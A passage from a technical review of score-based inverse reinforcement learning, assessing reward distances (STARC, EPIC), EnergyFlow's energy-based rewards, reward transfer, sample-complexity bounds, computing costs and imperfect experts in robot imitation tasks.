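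*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards for a particular environment. These distances remove shaping and any redistribution of reward over possible next states that leaves the expected reward unchanged, then rescale the rewards and measure the remaining difference. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. It bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, so a large distance proves that some policies would do badly. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind for their theorems about changed environments.

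In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. STARC was less accurate in a continuous task, where a simulated arm had to reach a target. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had distance 0 but came out at 0.90, while the exact opposite of the true reward came out at 1.71. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase the estimated distance. The rewards were still in the right order, so such estimates can help to rank methods even when their values are unreliable.

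EPIC and STARC can give different distances between the same two rewards. For the turnstile, the STARC distance between the true reward and the smallest equivalent one is 0 in the original room, because the two rewards agree while the turnstile works. Their EPIC distance is 0.43 if we weight all state-action pairs equally, because they can disagree in other environments, as they do when the turnstile jams. A study of whether LFIRL explains the expert's behaviour in the original environment should therefore report STARC, while a study of transfer needs EPIC or a STARC distance computed in the new environment.

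A small distance is reassuring only if the simulator's own reward is good. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows that the built-in rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk and crawl are easy to exploit. Two scripted policies earned high rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place.

Researchers who learn rewards from images already use EPIC, for example in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025). *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that EPIC reduces to ordinary correlation when both rewards depend only on the state reached. LFIRL's reward also depends on the action, so this simplification doesn't apply. None of the score-based studies described so far appears to report an EPIC or STARC distance.

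A fairer comparison would take little extra work for LFIRL. Its second stage already searches for the smallest reward among those that differ by shaping, which is one of the conversions Skalse and colleagues recommend. Applying the same step to the simulator's reward before computing the correlation would remove most of the arbitrary difference between it and the recovered reward. In the turnstile example, both rewards would become 0.03 and −2.29, and the correlation would rise from −1 to 1.

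## Tests by reuse: training robots on a recovered energy

Training a new agent on an inferred reward is a more practical test than comparing that reward with the simulator's. Ji and colleagues ran such a test on EnergyFlow, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. EnergyFlow trains a single network that both imitates the expert and supplies the reward.

### One network, two uses

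In the simulated tasks, the network receives the robot's last two observations, a noisy sequence of 16 actions and the noise level. Its design follows Diffusion Policy, except that it returns a single number, the energy, instead of a prediction of the noise. Ji and colleagues rescale all actions to mean 0 and variance 1, add noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 10, and train the network by denoising score matching.

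To act, the robot draws a random action sequence at the highest noise level and moves it down the energy gradient in 20 steps as the noise level falls. The noise schedule sets the step size, so the result is approximately a sample from the expert's distribution rather than the sequence with the lowest energy. EnergyFlow then computes the energy of the finished sequence at a noise level of about 0.01. For a soft-optimal expert, lower energy means a higher soft Q-value within the same state, so the negative energy is a candidate reward.

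Ji and colleagues compared EnergyFlow's success rates with other methods' on RoboMimic and Meta-World, two collections of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Benchmark | EnergyFlow | Diffusion Policy | IQ-Learn | NEAR | EBIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, five tasks | 93.8% | 91.2% | 69.8% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Meta-World, five tasks | 92.5% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 63.6% | 60.9% |

More than half of each lead EnergyFlow has over Diffusion Policy comes from one difficult task. EnergyFlow assembled a frame and hung a wrench on it in 84.2% of attempts, compared with 77.2% for Diffusion Policy. In Meta-World, it fitted a nut onto a peg in 82.6% of attempts, compared with 76.4%. The two methods' success rates were within a percentage point of each other on several easier tasks.

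On a real robot, EnergyFlow learned to put a bottle in a box and to pull open a drawer from ten demonstrations of each. It succeeded in all 20 attempts from each of three starting positions. Ji and colleagues report no results for competing methods on the real robot, so we can't rule out that the tasks were easy.

All these results depend only on the energy's gradient, not its offset, so they show that EnergyFlow imitates well but provide little evidence about how well its energy works as a reward.

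### Does the gradient constraint make learning easier?

Ji and colleagues argue that requiring the score to be a gradient also improves the policy. Their theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. A class that fits noise easily needs more data before its fit to real data means much. They prove these upper limits on the complexity:

- For arbitrary fields: ΛB√d/√n
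- For gradient fields: ΛL/√n

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the number of action dimensions. Λ limits the weights of the last layer, B limits the size of the features that feed into it, and L limits how steeply those features change with the input. A sequence of 16 actions with seven numbers each has d = 112, so √d is about 10.6. The limit for gradient fields is then lower if L is less than about 10.6 times B.

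This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lower upper limit does not prove lower complexity. L can also grow with √d, since it adds up the features' sensitivity to every input. Modelling a precise expert requires a steep energy, and therefore a large L or large weights. A simpler, valid argument is that the gradient fields within any class are a subset of it, and a subset cannot fit noise better than the whole class. But the theorem's two classes are not nested in this way, and the simpler argument doesn't show how large the benefit is.

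Khelifa and colleagues proved that circular errors leave the distribution of samples unchanged, which is also a reason to doubt that removing them improves imitation. EnergyFlow's better imitation may therefore come from its coarse denoising steps, where circular errors can matter, or from other differences in the network. In *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that requiring image models to produce gradient fields can limit what they can model, but that dropping the requirement can also hurt performance. They proposed encouraging gradient fields without enforcing them.

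### How score errors affect preferences

Another theorem limits the error in EnergyFlow's preferences between actions. If the learned score is wrong by at most η at every action in a given state, the learned difference in energy between two actions is wrong by at most η times the distance between them. The proof adds up the score error along the straight line from one action to the other. If η is 0.5 per centimetre and the actions are 2 cm apart, the error is at most 1, so any learned difference greater than 1 ranks them correctly.

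η must cover every action on the line, including those the expert never takes, but score matching minimises only the average squared error over the data. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) gives an example where the learned score is reliable only near the peaks of the density. In a small statistical problem, *Simulation-based Inference via Langevin Dynamics with Score Matching* (2025) measured a much larger score error at parameter values that were rare in training. Proofs about sampling from diffusion models commonly assume only a small mean squared error, as *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models are optimally adaptive to unknown low dimensionality* (2024) points out. That is often enough for generating samples, but not for this theorem.

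The earlier example of two groups of actions, centred on −5 and 5, shows how much the difference matters. A network that learns equal weights instead of 0.9 and 0.1 has a typical (root-mean-square) score error of about 0.003 over the expert's actions. Multiplying this by the distance of 10 between the centres gives an estimated error of only 0.03 in their energy difference, but the actual error is 2.2. The largest score error, in the gap between the groups, is 5, so the theorem allows an error of up to 50, which is correct but too loose to be useful here.

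Ji and colleagues call their assumption mild because networks with bounded weights are smooth. Smoothness limits how fast a network's output can change, but not how far the output is from the truth. For example, a network that returns zero everywhere is smooth, but if the expert's actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the network's estimate of the score is wrong by 50 at a distance of 0.5 from the mean. Smoothness does help where demonstrations are dense, because an error that is small on average and changes slowly can't be large there, but it doesn't rule out large errors in gaps between demonstrations.

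### The centred reward

Even with a perfect score, the energy contains an arbitrary offset for each state. Ji and colleagues remove it by comparing each action's energy with the mean energy of random actions in the same state:

r(s, a) = (mean of E(s, a′) over random a′) − E(s, a)

The random actions a′ come from a standard Gaussian, and in practice the mean is taken over 16 of them. Any offset appears in both terms and cancels. Ji and colleagues conclude that the centred reward reflects only relative preferences within a state.

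A Gaussian expert shows why this is not quite right. Let the expert's action in some state have mean 0 and standard deviation δ. The energy is a²/(2δ²) plus an offset. The average of a′² under a standard Gaussian is 1, so the mean energy is 1/(2δ²) plus the same offset, and the centred reward is

r(s, a) = (1 − a²) / (2δ²)

The table compares this with the log-density of the action, which is a safe reward in the expert's own environment.

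| Reward and action | Precise state (δ = 0.1) | Loose state (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred reward, expert's mean action | 50 | 2 |
| Centred reward, action 0.5 away | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| Log-density, expert's mean action | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| Log-density, action 0.5 away | −11.1 | −0.7 |

Both rewards rank the actions within each state correctly, but the centred reward exceeds the log-density by 48.6 for every action in the precise state and by only 2.2 in the loose one. Centring replaces an arbitrary offset with a definite one that favours states where the expert is precise. Even an action five standard deviations from the mean in the precise state gets a much higher reward than the best action in the loose state.

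This can reward an agent for never finishing. Suppose a robot has to put a peg in a hole, and the expert is most precise just before the end. Success ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that hovers over the hole, always acting 0.5 away from the expert's mean, collects 37.5 per step, for a discounted total of 3,750. Inserting the peg earns 50 once. If the reward were the log-density, hovering would total about −1,100, so the robot would insert the peg.

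Other imitation methods also have this problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it survival bias and shows that an agent with an always-positive reward may loop instead of completing its task.

The centred reward also depends on the expert's mean action. If the mean is m instead of 0, the reward for that action becomes (1 + m²)/(2δ²). In the loose state, a mean action of 2 raises this reward from 2 to 10. The reward is therefore also higher in states that call for unusually large movements, such as those far from the target.

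### Training new agents on the energy

Ji and colleagues trained new agents with SAC for 200,000 steps on two RoboMimic tasks. In Square, one arm fits a square nut onto a peg, while in Transport two arms pass a hammer between them. They compared the following rewards:

- **Sparse:** a reward only for success. Early learning was slow and noisy, because an agent had to succeed by chance before it received any signal.
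- **Raw energy:** the negative energy with its arbitrary offset. Agents improved at first but soon levelled off.
- **Centred energy:** agents came close to the success rates of those trained on the oracle reward.
- **Oracle:** a hand-designed reward that gives guidance at every step.
- **Centred energy plus sparse:** this combination did best.

The centred energy was thus a useful training signal, and the gap between it and the raw energy shows that the offset matters in practice. Ji and colleagues say the centred energy works because it depends on transitions between states rather than the density of states. But their formula contains only the current state and action, not the next state. A simpler explanation is that centring cancels the arbitrary offset.

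It is less clear why the agents didn't hover. The expert's precision may vary less in these tasks than in the example, or 200,000 steps may be too few for the agents to discover hovering. Adding the sparse reward helped, which would fit a weak incentive to delay, since a bonus for success counteracts it. Plotting the centred reward along the demonstrations would show whether it rises when the expert becomes more careful. Ji and colleagues also don't explain how they scored a SAC agent's actions with an energy trained on sequences of 16.

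On Square, the new agents succeeded in 95.3% of attempts, the same rate as EnergyFlow's own policy. Reinforcement learning on the energy therefore reproduced the expert's skill but did not improve on that policy. The agents also worked in the same environment as the expert, so the test doesn't show whether the reward transfers to other environments.

The results depended on the noise level at which the researchers computed the energy:

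| Noise level | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0107 | 0.020 | 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on Square | 94.2% | 95.3% | 88.4% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

Ji and colleagues describe the method as robust across the first three settings and attribute the later fall to blurring. They varied a time parameter by a factor of 100 over those three settings, but the noise changed by only 7%. Even for an expert who always acts identically, that change would shrink energy differences by at most about 13%, so blurring is unlikely to explain the drop from 95.3% to 88.4%. Variation between training runs, or the way the network uses the noise level as an input, could explain it better.

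Blurring is substantial at a noise level of 0.32. That much noise would also reduce the false preference for precise states, from 50 against 2 to about 4.5 against 1.4. But success was lowest at this level, which suggests that on this task the lost detail did more harm than the preference for precise states.

### The missing comparison with adversarial rewards

Ji and colleagues' experiments do not support their abstract's claim that the energy outperforms adversarial IRL methods as a reward for reinforcement learning. The SAC comparison includes no reward from any other IRL method, and neither GAIL nor AIRL appears in the results.

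The closest baseline to an adversarial one is Ji and colleagues' version of EBIL. Liu and colleagues' original EBIL is not adversarial, but Ji and colleagues describe an "adversarial setup" in their appendix, in which the energy and the learner train together. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they group EBIL with NEAR and IQ-Learn as non-adversarial methods. They compared only the resulting policy's success with EnergyFlow's, so even this comparison does not test one reward against another.

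A comparison with the log-density would be just as informative. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) derives a reward from it without a score or a classifier. The method clones the expert with a policy whose density is easy to compute, freezes a copy, and uses the copy's log-density relative to a reference policy, usually uniform, as the reward. In effect, this replaces EnergyFlow's mean energy with the exact normaliser.

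The log-density can be unreliable as a reward far from the demonstrations, where a cloned policy may be confident without data to support it. Watson and colleagues therefore use a network that returns to the reference policy in unfamiliar states, which makes the reward there zero. In familiar states, the expert's actions earn positive rewards and other actions earn negative ones. This encourages the agent to return to familiar states.

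Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied this reward to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. To avoid survival bias, they shifted and clipped the reward so that it was always negative, which encourages the robot to finish. They then trained a small policy and averaged its actions with those of pi-0.5. In simulation, the success rate rose from 14% to 92% on threading, but only from 22% to 27% on nut assembly. When they replaced the learned reward with a fixed penalty per step, keeping the same starting policy and data, the success rate on threading was 0%. That comparison also removed a penalty for departing from the cloned policy, so the learned reward may not account for the whole difference.

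On a real robot, the method learned to push a cube along a marked track almost without failure after about 28 minutes of practice. After training on an equal amount of extra demonstration data, pi-0.5 succeeded about 50% of the time. These results show that a frozen reward can be useful on real hardware without a score or adversarial training. Neither group compared this reward with EnergyFlow's, so it is unclear whether the score offers any advantage for reuse.

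### Shifted starts and changed dynamics

Ji and colleagues also tested EnergyFlow's policy with objects in unusual starting positions. At medium and large shifts from the usual positions, it succeeded more often than Diffusion Policy and a flow-based policy, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. They attribute this advantage to the gradient constraint and support the explanation with an upper limit on errors in unfamiliar situations.

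That explanation has a gap, because the constraint applies only to changes in the action. The energy can vary in any way from one state to the next, and its action-gradient will still be a gradient within each state. The constraint therefore doesn't determine what the energy should be when the nut is somewhere new. EnergyFlow's network also differs from Diffusion Policy's in its activation functions, its pooling and the normalisation of its last layers. Training an unconstrained network that shares as many of these features as possible with EnergyFlow's would help isolate the effect of the constraint.

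The sizes of the shifts are also uncertain. Ji and colleagues take them from *DynaMimicGen* (Pomponi, Baraldo and colleagues, 2025), which defines three ranges of starting positions for Square. In the default range, the peg is fixed and the nut starts within a strip of 0.5 by 11.5 cm. The next range places the peg anywhere in a 40 cm square and the nut in an even longer area, and the widest also rotates the peg. Ji and colleagues' "small" shift corresponds to the default range, so it may not be a shift. Their "large" shift has the label D3, which doesn't match any of the three ranges.

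Wide ranges are hard even for policies trained on them. Pomponi and colleagues trained diffusion policies on demonstrations generated for each range, and these succeeded on Square in 87%, 47% and 23% of attempts. Outperforming other policies under such shifts is a practical advantage.

The researchers moved the objects but reused the finished policy instead of training a new agent on the energy from the new positions, so the result is not evidence that the reward transfers. Moving the objects also leaves the laws of motion unchanged. An expert's policy specifies what to do in every state, wherever the episode begins, so a perfect copy of the expert's actions would pass this test without any separate representation of the goal.

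Changing the robot's dynamics would distinguish a reward based on the expert's log-density from a reward for reaching the goal. Suppose a gripper is x cm from a peg, and the expert always commands a movement of x cm towards it, with the same precision at every distance. If a worn motor halves every movement, an agent that follows the expert's log-density still reaches the peg, in smaller and smaller steps. If the motor is wired backwards, the same agent moves from 4 cm away to 8 cm and then to 16 cm, earning the highest available reward at every step. The centred reward would increase as the agent moved away, because the expert's usual command grows with distance. A new agent trained on a reward for being at the peg would learn to reverse its commands.

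AIRL's state-only reward passed tests of this kind with a moved wall and a disabled ant. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward inferred from one environment has a general guarantee of transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. Its guarantee for transfer to any dynamics requires at least two experts whose environments differ sufficiently, as measured by the angles between the spaces that the transition laws define.

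Experiments in small environments support this. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* varied how much the environments differed. When rewards transferred perfectly, learning from a single environment worked as well as choosing among several. As the environments became more diverse, IRL, GAIL and behaviour cloning from a single environment all stopped improving, even with up to 100 demonstrations.

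The simulated tasks used for EnergyFlow would allow a similar test. The researchers could change the arm's response to commands or the friction of the nut, then train new agents on the frozen energy. Training agents on the true reward would show how hard the altered task is. Training others on the log-density and on an AIRL reward would show whether the energy transfers better than these alternatives.

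## Data and computing time: bounds and measurements

Researchers often call score-based methods efficient, which can mean that a method needs fewer demonstrations, fewer steps in the environment or less computing time. A method may use less of one and more of another, and the task determines which matters most. Demonstrations from a surgeon are expensive. Steps in the environment are quick in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

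### A bound on the demonstrations SMILING needs

Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse SMILING's learner can do than the expert, measured by the true cost of the task, which the learner never sees. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, N the number of recorded expert states, and |G| the number of candidate functions that the score network can represent. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the gap in total cost is at most

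√(Var · log|G| / N) + H · log|G| / N

Var is the smaller of the expert's and the learner's variance in total cost across episodes. If Var is close to zero, only the second term remains, and doubling the data halves it. Wu and colleagues contrast this with earlier bounds for adversarial methods that compare the averages of a learned function over expert and learner states. Those bounds shrink like H√(log|G|/N), so halving them takes four times as much data.

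Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode has 1,000 steps, log|G| is 10 and the recordings contain 5,000 states. Then log|G|/N is 0.002. The older bound allows a gap of about 45, and the new one allows 2 if Var is negligible. The older bound would need 2.5 million states to reach 2. However, the proof multiplies the new bound's second term by at least 20, which would raise the 2 to 40, so the advantage becomes clear only with more data.

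The theorem also states a tighter bound than its proof supports. The proof uses the variance of the cost at a single random step, multiplied by H², instead of the variance of the episode's total cost. Suppose H = 1,000 and the expert is equally likely to incur a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, independently of earlier steps. The total then varies little between episodes, with a variance of 250 around a mean of 500. But the single-step variance of 1/4, multiplied by H², is 250,000, which makes the first term of the bound 22 instead of 0.7.

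This objection does not apply to the part of the theorem that replaces Var with H times the expected total cost, because a cost between 0 and 1 never has a variance larger than its mean. If the expert's total cost is 2 per episode, the bound in the example is 2 + 2 = 4, before constants. The proof therefore supports the fast rate for experts who almost never incur a cost, but not for every expert with steady results.

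The comparison with earlier bounds rests on several further assumptions:

- The candidate functions include the exact score of every policy that the learner might try.
- Reinforcement learning finds the best policy in every round, and the number of rounds is unlimited.
- The learner is able to represent the expert's policy.
- The recorded states are independent samples, although successive states in an episode resemble each other.

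The bound also limits only the difference in performance between learner and expert, so it doesn't guarantee that SMILING's cost function resembles the true one.

The fast rate does not require a score either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the min-max form of IRL, in which the reward and policy are optimised against each other, as in adversarial methods. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, they prove that the squared error in the weights and the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's both shrink like 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Their measure of error in the weights ignores changes that leave behaviour unchanged. They also prove that, in deterministic environments, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

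*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for a reward recovered from a finite amount of data. It uses a least-squares rule to select one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. This rule is a convention, like LFIRL's preference for small rewards. More demonstrations bring the estimate closer to the selected reward, which may not be the expert's own.

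### Learning a score in many dimensions

The term log|G| leaves out most of the difficulty of learning a score, because it applies only when there is a finite list of candidates that includes the right one. Without such a list, the amount of data needed depends heavily on the number of dimensions d. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) shows that, if the score of the clean data doesn't change too abruptly, the best possible squared error in estimating it from n samples shrinks like n^(−2/(d+4)).

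The error averaged over all noise levels shrinks faster. *Approximation Families and the Statistical Efficiency of Denoising Score Matching* (2026) derives a rate of n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for this average, where s measures the smoothness of the density. The table uses s = 2, which roughly matches the condition for the clean score, and shows how many times more data is needed to cut the squared error tenfold.

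| Dimensions | Average over noise levels | Clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 316 |
| 7 | 562 | 316,000 |
| 112 | 10²⁹ | 10⁵⁸ |

A single command to a robot arm could have seven dimensions, while EnergyFlow's action sequences have 112. The average over noise levels determines how closely generated samples match the data, and SMILING's bound also uses such an average. Inferring preferences from the score requires the quantity in the right-hand column. Good imitation can therefore need far less data than a good reward, even when both come from the same network.

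Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models*, show that the score gets harder to learn as the noise shrinks. With almost no assumptions about the density, halving the standard deviation of a small amount of noise multiplies the best possible squared error by 2^(d+2) in d dimensions, which is 512 when d = 7. For smooth densities, the error eventually stops growing. In one dimension, Dou, Kotekal and colleagues (2024), in *From optimal score matching to optimal sampling*, find that it levels off at n^(−2/5) for smoothness s = 2, the same rate as for the clean score. LFIRL and EnergyFlow gave their best results at or near the lowest noise levels tested, where the score is hardest to learn.

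These rates describe the worst case, and real demonstrations have more structure. The 112 numbers in an action sequence are successive commands in one smooth movement, which leaves far fewer than 112 free to vary. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) proves that diffusion models avoid the dependence on d when the data lie on a low-dimensional plane. According to *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024), they can also find an unknown plane of this kind from the data. *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (2026) suggests that such hidden structure may explain why diffusion models succeed on images.

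This structure helps imitation more than reward inference. If an expert always moves two joints together, the recordings show that the expert avoids moving them separately, but not how bad each separate movement would be.

More denoising steps cannot make up for a poor estimate of the score. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from the known bounds that the statistical difficulty lies in estimating the score, and that sampling adds little error once the estimate is good.

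### Experiments with fewer demonstrations

Wu and colleagues tested how much expert data SMILING needs on one task, a walking humanoid. They trained it and the adversarial method DAC on six datasets ranging from 1,000 to 125,000 expert states, with five runs for each size. SMILING did better at every size. It approached the expert's level with 5,000 states, while DAC needed 25,000.

This agrees with the direction the theory predicts but doesn't confirm the rate. Under the older bound, a constant 2.2 times smaller would also cut the data needed by a factor of five. A better test would be to plot the remaining gap against the number of states and measure how steeply it falls.

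Diffusion models have also reduced the number of demonstrations needed in adversarial methods. On a maze with a simulated four-legged ant, DIFO's success rate fell only from 80% to 70% when the number of expert trajectories was cut from 200 to 50. The best of the other methods at 200 trajectories fell to 20%. With 25 trajectories, DIFO still succeeded about 20% of the time, while the others almost always failed. The study also cites DIFO's faster learning as evidence of sample efficiency, but that speed is measured in environment steps, not demonstrations.

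DiffAIL, another adversarial method, came close to the expert's performance or surpassed it with a single trajectory per task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's ability to recognise expert behaviour it hasn't seen. They trained classifiers on four trajectories and tested them on 36 others from the same expert. Depending on the task, DiffAIL's classifier recognised 93% to 99% of the state-action pairs as expert, and GAIL's recognised 82% to 91%. However, the test contained only expert data, so a classifier that labelled everything as expert would have scored 100%.

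The results for DIFO and DiffAIL suggest that a diffusion network can make better use of a few demonstrations even when it is trained against a learner. Wu and colleagues' reduced-data test compared SMILING only with DAC, whose classifier is an ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether regression needs fewer demonstrations than a diffusion classifier.

Chen and colleagues tested how less data affects the reward that LFIRL recovers. They repeated their experiments with half and a quarter of the demonstrations, which left about 500 for each maze, 50 each for the pen and Push-T, and only about five for the kitchen. Performance declined as the data shrank. They explain that expert actions anchor the estimate of Q, so fewer demonstrations leave larger areas unanchored. The high data requirements of low-noise scores are consistent with this decline. Chen and colleagues call LFIRL competitive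 even with reduced data, but they describe testing only LFIRL, so the experiment doesn't show whether AIRL or maximum-likelihood IRL would have declined more or less.

The relative-reward method, which compares an expert model with a baseline model, seemed much less sensitive to the amount of data. In the main maze experiments, which used datasets of 10 million transitions, the reward peaked within one cell of the true goal in 78% of cases. With 10,000 transitions, a thousandth of the data, it did so in 75%. The test with less data covered only 24 cases, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points, and a sizeable decline could have gone undetected. It also checked only the position of the peak. A few dozen trajectories that all end in the same place are enough to locate a goal, but may not be enough to learn accurate rewards along the way.

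### Steps in the environment

SMILING's bound depends only on the number of demonstrations because Wu and colleagues set the errors from the rest of the training to zero. The full theorem adds those errors to the squared score error. One of them typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, and each round requires a new search for the best policy. Reducing this error to the 0.002 of the earlier example would take about 250,000 rounds, ignoring constants. On five of the six main tasks, SMILING trained for 3 million steps in total, which would leave 12 steps for each search. The theorem reduces the number of demonstrations needed by assuming almost unlimited training, so it doesn't imply that SMILING needs fewer steps in the environment.

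Some lower bounds for IRL also mainly concern data about the environment. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data it takes to find the whole set of rewards compatible with an expert. They assume a simulator that can start from any state with any action. In the worst case, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

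(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the accuracy and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 100 states, 5 actions, episodes of 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5 billion. Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves the same rate up to logarithms. The factor S in the brackets reflects the cost of learning where each action leads, since every action may lead to any of S states.

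*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a much smaller minimum, of order S log S, or about 460 for 100 states. This bound is for finding only one reward that produces the desired policy, and it assumes that the observer estimates the transition probabilities from recorded trajectories. Neither result gives a minimum number of demonstrations for a robot with continuous movements.

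A score-based method can avoid learning the transitions if it only compares actions within a state, as EnergyFlow's energy does. Separating the immediate reward from future value requires information about what happens next. LFIRL gets this information from recorded transitions, including those of its reference policy.

Chen and colleagues call LFIRL fully offline because it doesn't interact with the environment during training. But collecting the reference policy's data beforehand requires steps in the environment. A comparison with an adversarial method should include these steps, along with any used later to train a new agent on the reward.

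The main comparison gave LFIRL and the other methods an equal "environment-step budget", but a step meant a new interaction for methods that practise in the environment and a transition drawn from a stored dataset for offline methods. Offline methods can reuse a stored transition without the robot interacting with the environment again. The equal budgets therefore make training runs similar in length but don't equalise the use of the environment.

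### Computing time

The clearest evidence for shorter running times also comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran each method separately on the same type of hardware. The table gives average running times in hours. LFIRL's times include training the diffusion policy.

| Task | LFIRL | Fastest other method | Maximum-likelihood IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 (AIRL) | 9.76 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 (DRAIL) | 13.80 |
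| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 (DRAIL) | 13.33 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 (DRAIL) | 18.42 |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 (AIRL) | 9.50 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 (CLARE) | 18.52 |

LFIRL was between 1.7 and 3.2 times faster than the fastest alternative on each task. On the kitchen task, AIRL took 9.55 hours, about five times as long as LFIRL. Using an already trained diffusion policy reduced LFIRL's time on that task from 1.87 to 1.52 hours.

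Adversarial training can't be the main reason the other methods were slower than LFIRL. The fastest alternative was AIRL or DRAIL, both adversarial, on five of the six tasks, and CLARE, which learns from a fixed dataset, on the pen task. Maximum-likelihood IRL has no classifier, yet it took two to seven times as long as AIRL on the five tasks with times for both. Chen and colleagues attribute LFIRL's speed to the absence of a loop between reward and policy, and these times support that explanation. A method without a score could gain the same advantage if it also trained each part only once.

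The times show how long each method took to process the same number of steps, not how long it took to learn a reward of a given quality. If AIRL's reward stopped improving halfway through, its time still includes the second half. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the times include training an SAC agent on the finished reward, which is necessary only for someone who wants a new agent. In the larger mazes, agents trained on LFIRL's reward reached the goal in fewer than 40% of attempts, so a short time there doesn't necessarily mean that the method learned a useful reward quickly.

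DiffAIL shows that a method can save demonstrations and still take longer to train. With the standard ten noise levels, Wang and colleagues measured these times for the same number of training steps:

| Method | Cheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3.1 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| DiffAIL | 6.2 hours | 6.4 hours | 7.5 hours | 9.5 hours |

DiffAIL needs more time because it computes the denoising error at every noise level before it can give a reward. Using only two levels cut the time on the walker to 8.4 hours, but some runs collapsed.

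SMILING's cost function also requires a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues average it over 500 noise samples for each state and run two networks on each sample, so each state takes 1,000 network evaluations. DAC's classifier, which has the same architecture, needs only one. Many of SMILING's evaluations can run in parallel, so training doesn't take 1,000 times as long. But its stable training and smaller need for demonstrations don't show that it is fast.

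Training the diffusion models takes up nearly all the computing time in the relative-reward method. Training one took about 24 hours on an older graphics card, while fitting the reward took about 2 hours for a maze and 4.5 hours for a walking or running task. The method needs both an expert model and a baseline model, so learning a single maze reward from scratch would take about 50 hours. Each further goal in the same maze would take about 26 hours, because the baseline can be reused.

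## Experts who do not choose as the theory assumes

A score-based method infers how much an expert cares about an action from how tightly the recorded actions cluster around it. This works if the expert is soft-optimal, because such an expert makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. Real experts also make mistakes because their hands shake or their attention wanders, and these mistakes need not become rarer when more reward is at stake.

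### Tremor

Suppose two operators steer a needle towards the same point and care equally about missing it. Their hands shake with standard deviations of 0.1 mm and 0.2 mm, so the variances are 0.01 and 0.04 mm², and the scores have slopes of −100 and −25. If we assume a temperature of 1 for both, the inferred Q has a curvature of 100 for the first operator and 25 for the second, so the steadier operator appears to care four times as much about accuracy.

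Giving the second operator a temperature four times as high would correct this example. But no temperature can correct for tremor that stays the same whatever is at stake. Let the second operator choose a target soft-optimally, with α = 1, and then miss it because of the tremor:

| True curvature of Q | Variance of chosen targets | Variance of recorded movements | Inferred curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
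| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0401 | 24.9 |

The inferred curvature can't exceed 25 however delicate the tissue is, so the error is greatest where precision matters most. Equipment can also make the inferred curvature too high. A guide rail that holds the needle to within 0.01 mm produces a curvature of 10,000, even if the operator doesn't care where the needle goes.

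Tremor can also distort the inferred trade-offs between errors. If an operator's hand shakes by 0.1 mm vertically and 0.2 mm sideways, the inferred penalty is 1.1 for a vertical error of 0.15 mm and 0.8 for a sideways error of 0.25 mm. A new agent would choose the larger error, although the operator minds errors in both directions equally.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) has the same problem, because its ideal reward has the same curvatures of 100 and 25. But when the operator has several distinct entry points, tremor harms a score more than it harms a classifier like AIRL's. The operator's preference still shows in how often they use each point, and the spread around each point reflects only tremor. A low-noise score captures this spread but very little of the frequencies, which a classifier does capture.

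### Experts who never vary

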